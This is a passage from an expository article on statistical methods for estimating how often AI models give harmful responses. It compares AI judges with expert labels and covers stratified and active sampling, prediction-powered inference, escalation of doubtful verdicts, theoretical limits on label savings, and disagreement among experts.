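Suppose the standing judge makes no false alarms in its pilot and misses one harmful response. Its estimated false positive rate is 1/12 and its estimated miss rate is 2/12, so κ is 0.5. If the judge flags 6.7% of responses and the experts can provide 200 labels, the formula assigns 18 labels to harmful items and 182 to harmless ones. The standard error of the corrected harmful rate is then 1.9 points, compared with 2.5 points for an equal split of 100 each. Lee and colleagues also got shorter intervals with this method than with an equal split in simulations with 200 labels.

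But nobody knows which responses are harmful until an expert has read them. At 2% prevalence, experts would have to read about 900 random responses to find 18 harmful ones. They could find 18 by reading about 67 flagged responses, but the judge's estimated sensitivity would then always be 100%, because it flagged all of them. The algorithm is more useful when the evaluator already has labelled examples that were collected without regard to the judge's verdicts, and when the judge has the same error rates on those examples as on the current responses. Even then, 1.9 points is nearly four times the standard error from 100 labels in each verdict group.

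### Topics, attacks and tested models

Stratifying by topic rarely makes the estimate of the overall rate much more precise when harm is uncommon. Suppose half the responses concern topics with a harmful rate of 0.5%, and the other half concern topics with a rate of 3.5%. Sampling both halves in proportion reduces the variance by only about 1%, because nearly all the variation is between responses on the same topic. The gain is larger when the groups differ more. If half the responses come from a jailbreak that succeeds 10% of the time and half from one that succeeds 60% of the time, dividing the labels equally between the two reduces the variance by 27%.

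The stronger reason to stratify this way is that the judge's error rates may differ between groups. A random sample of 200 might contain only two or three responses about biology, so the evaluator could fail to notice that the judge grades biology badly. Setting a minimum number of responses for each topic prevents this. The evaluator can also give the judge's verdicts more weight in groups where the judge is more accurate, as *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) proposes.

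However, each extra group leaves fewer labels for the others. With ten attacks and 200 labels, each attack gets 20. If an attack succeeds 30% of the time, its estimated success rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The evaluator can combine the groups into a reasonable overall estimate but can't estimate the success rate of any single attack precisely. Very small groups can also worsen the overall estimate. Liu and colleagues found that with 100 labels on one dataset, dividing each of its four task categories into ten score groups left 30 of the 40 groups with two labels each. Five groups per category gave a lower error.

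To compare models, an evaluator needs labels for each of them. A sampling method that improves most of the individual estimates can still make it harder to identify the best model. Liu and colleagues compared 19 question-answering systems using 250 labels for each. Giving more labels to groups where the automatic scores suggested more uncertainty reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems. But it identified the best system in 97.2% of trials, compared with 99.1% when the number of labels was proportional to group size. A ranking depends on the errors in the differences between systems, so an evaluator who wants one needs a sampling method that estimates those differences well.

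### Many templates or many responses from each

Responses from the same prompt template tend to resemble each other, so a fixed number of expert labels provides the most information when each response comes from a different template. Grading several responses from each template may still be better if experts need time to learn about each new subject.

Suppose each new template takes C minutes of preparation and each response takes c minutes to grade. Sampling n responses from each of k templates costs k(C + nc) minutes, and the variance is proportional to [1 + (n − 1)r] / (kn), where r is the correlation between labels from the same template. For a fixed amount of time, the variance is smallest when

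n = √[(C/c) × (1 − r)/r].

With 20 minutes of preparation, 5 minutes per response and a correlation of 0.3, this gives about three responses per template. The table shows what 5,000 minutes of expert time would yield.

| Responses per template | Templates | Responses graded | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 143 | 429 | 268 |
| 10 | 71 | 714 | 193 |

Grading ten responses per template produces more than three times as many labels as grading one, but slightly less information. When preparation takes almost no time, as with short refusals on familiar subjects, one response per template is best.

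Evaluators also have to choose between having experts label new responses and getting second opinions on old ones. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that, under particular assumptions about binary comparisons, labelling more items can be better than relabelling the same ones if the budget is large enough. A few second opinions are still useful for checking how often the experts agree.

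### Sampling doubtful cases more often

Evaluators can also direct experts to responses that the judge seems likely to have misjudged, such as those on which a second judge disagrees. Suppose a second judge flags 300 of the 9,330 responses that the standing judge passed, including 15 of the 20 harmful responses it missed. Experts then label 80 responses that the standing judge flagged, 40 of the 300 disputed ones and 80 of the 9,030 that both judges passed. They have a nearly 90% chance of finding at least one missed harmful response among the 40, and the standard error falls to 0.4 points. If both judges miss mostly the same harmful responses, the disputed group will contain few of them and this method will help less.

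Each labelled response is weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection. A response that had a 40 in 300 chance counts as 7.5 responses, while one from the group that both judges passed counts as about 113. This works only if every response has some chance of selection. The low-confidence sampling in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) takes the items on which the model is least confident, so the remaining items have no chance of selection, and no weight can make the chosen ones represent them.

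Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out the best selection chances for a version of prediction-powered inference. For each response, the calculation uses

verdict + (expert label − verdict) / chance of selection

if an expert labels it, and the verdict alone otherwise. The evaluator averages these values. The best chance is proportional to the square root of the verdict's expected squared error, except that experts should label every response whose expected error is above a certain threshold. This approach, called active sampling, helps most when the judge is much more reliable on some responses than on others.

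For a yes-or-no verdict, the expected squared error is the probability that the verdict is wrong. In the running example, this is 73% for flagged responses and 0.2% for unflagged ones, so a flagged response should be about 18 times as likely to get a label. With 200 labels on average, this gives a standard error of 0.7 points, compared with 1.6 for the same correction with labels chosen at random. The simple stratified sample, with 100 labels in each group, has a lower standard error of 0.5 points, largely because it fixes the number of labels in each group.

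Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested RobustASI, a more elaborate method that uses the labels from a pilot to adjust each case's chance of selection. RobustASI beat a version of itself that gave every case an equal chance on 18 of the 19 question-answering systems, but it beat proportional sampling from ten score groups on only four. It also went over its label budget in about 48% of runs, because it controls only the expected number of labels.

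Active methods often use the judge's confidence to choose cases for the experts, because the evaluator doesn't yet know where the judge is wrong, but that confidence can be misplaced. For one of the 19 systems, the automatic scorer rated every answer in the top group as almost certain to have support from its cited source, but people found support for only 77% of them. A rule based on the scorer's confidence cut that group's labels from 25 to 5, and the mean squared error of the overall estimate rose by 72%. For another system, the same rule halved the error because it moved labels away from groups in which every answer had the same human grade.

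Making the scorer's probabilities less extreme before allocating labels reduced the error in 20 of 27 cases, partly because it made the allocation closer to proportional. Shen and colleagues use confidence groups of about equal size and allocate labels either proportionally or with extra labels for the less certain groups.

Using a pilot to find the doubtful groups didn't reliably solve the problem. Liu and colleagues spent at least a fifth of the labels on a pilot and used the results to allocate the rest. The estimates were worse for all 19 systems than when they allocated labels by automatic scores alone. Averaging the two allocations improved the estimates for 17 systems, but the nominal 95% intervals then contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. On the preference datasets, averaging helped in only one of eight tests.

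*Metric Match* (2026) instead aims to estimate how closely a judge's scores follow human scores. It uses labels from an ensemble of models to choose texts for people to grade. If those models share one of the judge's mistakes, the chosen texts are unlikely to include examples of it.

### Escalating the verdicts that the judge is unsure about

An evaluator can also use experts to replace doubtful verdicts rather than to measure the judge's error rate. The evaluator accepts a verdict if the judge is confident enough and otherwise sends the item to a stronger judge or a person. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a version with a statistical guarantee for judges that compare two answers.

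One study found that judges' own confidence scores overstated how often people would agree with them. The researchers therefore prompted each judge five times, each time with example preferences meant to imitate a different human annotator, and averaged the resulting probabilities. They set the confidence threshold using a few hundred comparisons that people had already labelled. Starting with a very strict threshold, they calculated an upper limit on how often people disagreed with the judge's verdicts above that threshold, then lowered the threshold step by step as long as the limit stayed within the target. If a judge's confidence is below the threshold, the comparison goes to a stronger model. If no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict, and an evaluator could send the case to people.

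On Chatbot Arena comparisons, with a target of 85% agreement with people, the method judged 63% of pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 runs. When GPT-4 judged every pair, it agreed with people on about 78% of them. Human annotators agreed with each other less on the pairs the method left out (82%) than on the pairs it judged (90%), so the method tended to leave out pairs that people also find difficult.

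The guarantee covers average agreement across the accepted verdicts, which is a weak requirement when harm is rare. If 2% of cases are harmful, a judge that confidently passes every case would meet a 95% target without escalating any.

The result also depends on whether the judge is unsure when it is wrong. Suppose the standing judge escalates 600 responses, and experts label all of them correctly. If these include 450 of the 490 false alarms and 5 of the 20 misses, the final harmful rate is 2.25%, close to the true 2%. But if the judge is confident about most of its false alarms, the 600 might include only 90 of them and the same 5 misses. The final rate is then 5.85%, even though the experts have labelled three times as many responses as in the earlier designs. The accepted verdicts still agree with experts 95.6% of the time, so this result would also meet a 95% target.

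Escalating only the items on which judges disagree has a similar weakness. Kohli's nine judges were sometimes unanimous and wrong, and this rule would have missed those errors. An evaluator using escalation should therefore also have experts label a random sample of the accepted verdicts. In the second case above, a sample of 200 would include about nine errors on average, enough to reveal the false alarms. But only 15 of the 9,400 accepted verdicts are missed harmful responses, and the sample would include none of them nearly three-quarters of the time.

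## When do a few expert-graded cases beat many automated ones?

A few expert labels beat many automated verdicts when the judge's bias is larger than the chance error in the small expert sample. At 2% prevalence, the standing judge's 10,000 verdicts estimate prevalence only about as accurately as nine expert labels would. At 30% prevalence, they are as accurate as about 4,500 expert labels, but an evaluator can't know this without asking experts.

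### Comparing total error

If p is the prevalence and a judge flags a share q of n responses, its expected squared error (squared bias plus variance) is (q − p)² + q(1 − q)/n. If experts label m random responses correctly, they have no bias and their expected squared error is p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of expert labels that would be as accurate as the judge:

m = p(1 − p) / [(q − p)² + q(1 − q)/n].

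In the running example, the bias is 4.7 points and the variance is tiny, so the judge's typical error (the square root of its expected squared error) is also 4.7 points. The formula gives 0.0196 / 0.0022, or about nine labels, and the result would be the same with a million verdicts instead of 10,000.

However, nine labels would make a very poor evaluation. Experts would find no harmful responses among the nine about 83% of the time, and the evaluator would report a rate of zero. Reporting zero without grading anything would be wrong by only 2 percentage points, less than half the judge's error.

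At 30% prevalence, the judge flags 30.5% of responses, a bias of half a point. Its typical error is 0.7 points, and experts would need about 4,500 labels to match it. The bias is small only because false alarms and missed harmful responses nearly cancel at this prevalence. If the judge's false positive rate were 8% instead of 5%, the bias would be 2.6 points, and about 300 expert labels would match the judge's 10,000 verdicts. A sensitivity of 80% instead of 90% would have a similar effect.

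The evaluator can't tell from the verdicts alone which of these cases applies. To estimate the bias with a standard error of half a point, the evaluator would have to pay for expert labels on about 2,600 randomly chosen items, more than half of the 4,500 labels that the judge was supposed to replace.

The standing judge's uncorrected verdicts estimate prevalence more accurately than 200 expert labels only if the prevalence is between about 16% and 56%. At 2% prevalence, the judge's false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1.2% to match the accuracy of the expert labels.

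### Cost and accuracy together

Suppose an AI grader's verdict costs one cent and an expert label costs $25, or 15 minutes at $100 an hour. These prices are invented, and long transcripts would cost more to grade. The table gives the typical error for several ways of spending the money.

| What the evaluator pays for | Cost | Error at 2% prevalence | Error at 30% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 verdicts | $100 | 4.7 points | 0.7 points |
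| 200 random expert labels | $5,000 | 1.0 points | 3.2 points |
| Both, combined with PPI++ | $5,100 | 0.9 points | 1.8 points |
| Both, with 100 labels from each verdict group | $5,100 | 0.5 points | 1.8 points |

At 30% prevalence, the uncorrected verdicts have an error of 0.7 points, compared with 1.8 for the PPI++ estimate, at a fiftieth of the price. But if the judge's false positive rate were 8%, the error of the uncorrected verdicts would rise to 2.6 points, while that of the PPI++ estimate would rise only to 2.0. The expert labels also let the evaluator calculate a margin of error that includes the judge's mistakes.

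If an evaluator is already paying for expert labels, adding an AI judge is usually worthwhile, because 10,000 of its verdicts cost as much as four expert labels. At 2% prevalence, 200 expert labels are about as informative as 700 labels of randomly chosen responses if the evaluator uses the verdicts to choose which responses the experts read. The extra 500 labels would have cost $12,500.

The advantage depends on the judge's verdicts being cheap. If each verdict cost $1, as it might for a long agent transcript, 10,000 verdicts would cost as much as 400 expert labels. With the same total budget, an evaluator could buy expert labels for 600 randomly chosen transcripts and get an error of 0.6 points at 2% prevalence, almost as good as the best design in the table. Having the judge grade only some of the transcripts would restore part of the saving.

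### Why a judge often can't halve the number of labels

In the table, combining the verdicts with expert labels for a random sample helps much more at 30% prevalence than at 2%. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove a general limit on this benefit in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. They consider an evaluator who has yes-or-no expert labels and verdicts for a small random sample, and verdicts alone for many more responses. The evaluator wants an estimate that is right on average, without assuming anything about how the judge treats particular prompts.

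Under these conditions, no method has a lower variance than PPI++ with the best weight. However many verdicts the evaluator collects, they can make the expert sample at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as informative, where ρ is the correlation between labels and verdicts. A correlation of 0.5 gives a factor of 1.33, and a correlation of 0.9 gives 5.3.

The paper's main theorem adds the condition that the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model succeeds. Then ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of expert labels needed. In a multiple-choice test, success means a correct answer, and the condition typically holds when an older model judges a newer and better one.

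In a safety test, success means a safe response, so the limit applies whenever the judge's mistakes are at least as common as harmful responses. It applies in the running example, where the judge agrees with experts on 94.9% of responses (a 5.1% error rate) and the tested model responds safely 98% of the time (a 2% harmful rate). This could happen even if the judge were far more capable than the tested model.

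If a judge does better than chance but makes at least as many mistakes as there are harmful responses, ρ² can't exceed one half. The mistakes are the harmful responses it misses plus its false alarms, while the harmful responses are the ones it misses plus the ones it correctly flags. There must therefore be at least as many false alarms as correct flags, so the judge's precision is at most 50%. For a better-than-chance judge, ρ² can't exceed precision multiplied by sensitivity, and sensitivity can't exceed 100%.

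The standing judge makes 510 mistakes, but there are only 200 harmful responses. Its precision is 27% and ρ² is about 0.23, so its verdicts make each random expert label at most 1.3 times as informative. To get close to a factor of two at this prevalence, the judge would have to catch every harmful response and raise only one false alarm for each. At 30% prevalence, mistakes are much rarer than harmful responses, so the condition no longer holds and the factor is about 3.5.

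Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge can agree with experts most of the time without reducing the number of expert labels needed. Suppose a judge flags a random 2% of responses without reading them. In the running example, it would agree with the experts about 96% of the time and report the right harmful rate on average. But its verdicts would be unrelated to which responses are harmful, so the experts would have to label as many responses as they would without it.

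Agreement with experts is also a weak guide to whether a judge can rank models correctly. If an evaluator knows only that the judge agrees with experts 95% of the time on each model, the judge could be overstating one model's score by 5 points and understating another's by 5 points. Only a true difference of more than 10 points would then guarantee the right order.

### The savings in practice

Dorner and colleagues usually measured savings below the limit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they used one model's answers as the key for grading others. The savings factor stayed below two except when leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge and expert preferences as the labels, the factor approached two for some models but never reached it.

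Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts improved the results. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge on MMLU, the factor was slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge. It stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are old, but the theorem depends on how the judge's accuracy compares with the tested model's, so it can also apply to new models.

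Some corrections can do worse than using the expert labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when error-rate inversion has a lower variance than using the same number of human labels alone, assuming unlimited judge verdicts and a large number of labels. If the judge is equally accurate on harmful and harmless responses, it must be right at least 85.4% of the time even in the most favourable case, when half the responses are harmful. At 95% accuracy, inversion helps only when between about 6% and 94% of responses are harmful. If only 2% are harmful, the judge must be right about 98% of the time.

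None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons involving an older model, Alpaca-13B, was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on a different benchmark, AlpacaEval, so the task matters as well as the judge.

A better judge can raise the limit above two. Dorner and colleagues show that the limit rises to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the tested model, and to eight if it makes a quarter as many. In the running example, the judge's error rate would have to fall from 5.1% to 1% for the limit to reach four. Such an improvement is more realistic when judging is much easier than the task itself, for example when the judge only has to check a response against a detailed answer key. Training a specialised judge could also help if there are plenty of labelled examples.

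The theorem assumes that the expert-graded cases are a random sample, so it doesn't rule out larger gains from choosing them more carefully. At 2% prevalence, labelling 100 flagged and 100 unflagged responses makes the 200 labels about 3.5 times as informative with the same judge. Most of that gain comes from sampling flagged responses far more often than a random sample would. In tests with strong models, Dorner and colleagues found that combining the judge's verdicts with stratified labels rarely gave more than a twofold gain over stratified labels alone.

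### What RAND compared

The study by Dev and colleagues at RAND provides real costs, but for non-experts rather than experts. They tested five ways of prompting judges, using five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, on four sets of material that experts had already graded:

- 235 school essays
- 48 long answers to specialised biology questions, each graded by three biologists with doctorates
- records of AI agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software
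- 596 HarmBench responses, each graded by three people

With a single plain rubric, GPT-4.1's scores differed from the expert scores by an average of 13.4% of the scoring scale on the essays, 12.0% on the biology answers, 9.8% on HarmBench and 3.8% on the DNA tasks. These averages show the size of the errors but not whether the scores were too high or too low, so they can't be used as the bias in the total-error formula.

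The plain rubric usually did as well as or better than more elaborate methods. On HarmBench, it reduced error by 21 to 25 percentage points compared with Prometheus, an older model trained specifically for grading. On the DNA tasks, it reduced error by at most 9 points compared with a smaller general-purpose model. Asking a model to rewrite the rubric in more detail could make results much worse. With the rewritten HarmBench rubric, GPT-4.1's error rose from 9.8% to 43.6%.

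The comparison with people used a much smaller sample. Three administrative assistants each graded 47 different essays, and three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology each graded all 48 biology answers. After adjusting for differences between graders, GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than theirs on the essays and 1.5 points lower on the biology answers. The biology difference was not statistically significant, and both differences were smaller than the study was designed to detect reliably.

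The cost difference is much clearer. Each assistant took about five hours to grade 47 essays, at a cost of $300, while GPT-4.1 graded the same number in ten seconds for $0.19. Grading the biology answers took a person four hours and cost $240, while the judge took 16 seconds and cost $0.16. The judge was about 1,500 times cheaper, and would still have been at least 400 times cheaper if the human graders had been paid the usual rates for online workers.

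These results don't show that a judge can replace experts. The study treated the experts' scores as correct, so it couldn't compare the judge's errors with theirs. It also didn't have non-experts grade HarmBench responses or the DNA tasks. Its cost estimates assume that expert labels for checking the judge already exist, but an evaluator starting a new safety test would have to pay for them.

### When the experts are wrong

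Dev and colleagues suggest that mistakes in the expert labels may account for some of the judges' remaining error. Such mistakes can also bias the experts' estimate, which changes the comparison of total error. If experts in the running example mislabel 1% of harmless responses as harmful, the typical error of an estimate from 200 labels rises from 1.0 to 1.6 points, still only a third of the judge's error. At 30% prevalence, the same rate of mislabeling gives the experts a bias of 0.7 points, equal to the judge's typical error. However many responses those experts label, their estimate would then be no more accurate than the judge's uncorrected verdicts.

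Experts can differ much more than this. Afrasyab (*Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, 2026) deleted the second half of users' last messages in medical conversations and tested whether models recognised that information was missing. Two independent clinicians graded the same 50 responses without seeing the judges' verdicts. One called 52% of the responses appropriate and the other 70%. They agreed on 74% of responses (kappa = 0.47).

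The four judges, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, called between 66% and 84% of the responses appropriate. All four were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician. The choice of expert therefore affects how biased a judge appears. The sample was small, and the deletions sometimes left a question that a model could still answer, which may have made some responses harder to grade consistently.

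Other studies from 2026 also report how well experts agree with each other and with judges. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) had two experts rate three aspects of emotional support. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had pairs of business experts grade six models' long answers to each question, and compared the resulting rankings. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had a different group of five experts choose the better research report in each of ten pairs. The measures differ, so the figures in the table are comparable only within a row.

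| Study | Measure | Experts with each other | Judge with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afrasyab | Kappa | 0.47 | 0.26 to 0.55 |
| *What Users Cannot See* | Weighted kappa | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.63 to 0.72, with the experts' average |
| Arnal and colleagues | Rank correlation | 0.34 to 0.43 | 0.47 to 0.51 |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | Same choice | 58% | 68% |

In the last two rows, the judge agreed with individual experts more than the experts agreed with each other. This can happen even if the judge is no more accurate than an expert. A judge that usually picks what most experts favour will agree with more of them than an expert who is sometimes in the minority, even if the majority is wrong. The 68% is also uncertain (95% interval 54% to 80%) because it comes from only ten pairs of reports.

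A judge looks better when compared with the experts' average than with individual experts, because averaging removes some of each expert's individual error. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the average correlation between two of the 16 experts was only 0.158, while the judge's correlation with the experts' average was substantially higher. But a seventeenth expert who was no better than the others would have a correlation of about 0.34 with that average, so the judge would have to exceed 0.34, rather than 0.158, to stand out from the experts.

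An AI judge can also rank models much as experts do but give them biased scores. In the study by Arnal and colleagues, the judge gave the strongest model 4.54 out of 5 and the weakest 2.72, while the experts gave them 4.14 and 3.04. The judge put the models in the right order but exaggerated the gap between the best and worst by about two thirds. The company that created the benchmark ran the study, which tested only one judge.

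More specific grading criteria can reduce disagreement. In *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how AI agents respond to security breaches, three judges scored specific checkpoints under a fixed rubric. Their scores closely matched those of one security expert (weighted kappa 0.94), but the result doesn't show whether another expert would have given the same scores. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked six annotators whether responses violated a particular rule. The judge's kappa with the annotators was 0.71, within 0.05 of the annotators' agreement with each other.

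Experts sometimes disagree about what a good response is, and a clearer rubric may not settle this. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses. Their agreement was low, with intraclass correlations of 0.087 to 0.295. The study attributes this to systematic differences in how the psychiatrists thought an AI should respond, despite their similar training. The average of their scores would be a compromise between those views, so an AI judge that matched it closely might not match any of the three psychiatrists.

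Similar training can also lead experts to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between three experts' errors were 0.4, their votes would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes under the design effect formula. As with a panel of judges, having all three label the same responses would then remove less error than the evaluator might expect.

Fatigue may also cause errors. Grading six long answers to one *EuroExec* question took about five hours. If experts become less careful over time and read one model's answers last, their fatigue could look like a difference between models. Arnal and colleagues hid the models' names and shuffled the answers, which should prevent fatigue from consistently favouring one model. An evaluator can also repeat a few responses later in the session to see whether experts give them the same grade. The psychiatrists rated each response only once, so their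 study couldn't measure whether they would grade the same response consistently.

With a small panel, the choice of experts can matter more than the number of labels. The two clinicians' rates of 52% and 70% imply a standard deviation between clinicians of about 13 points, though an estimate from two people is very rough. If one clinician graded 200 responses, the sampling error would be only about 3.4 points, much less than the uncertainty from the choice of clinician. Dividing the same 200 responses at random among four clinicians would roughly halve the uncertainty from the choice of clinician, to about 6 points.
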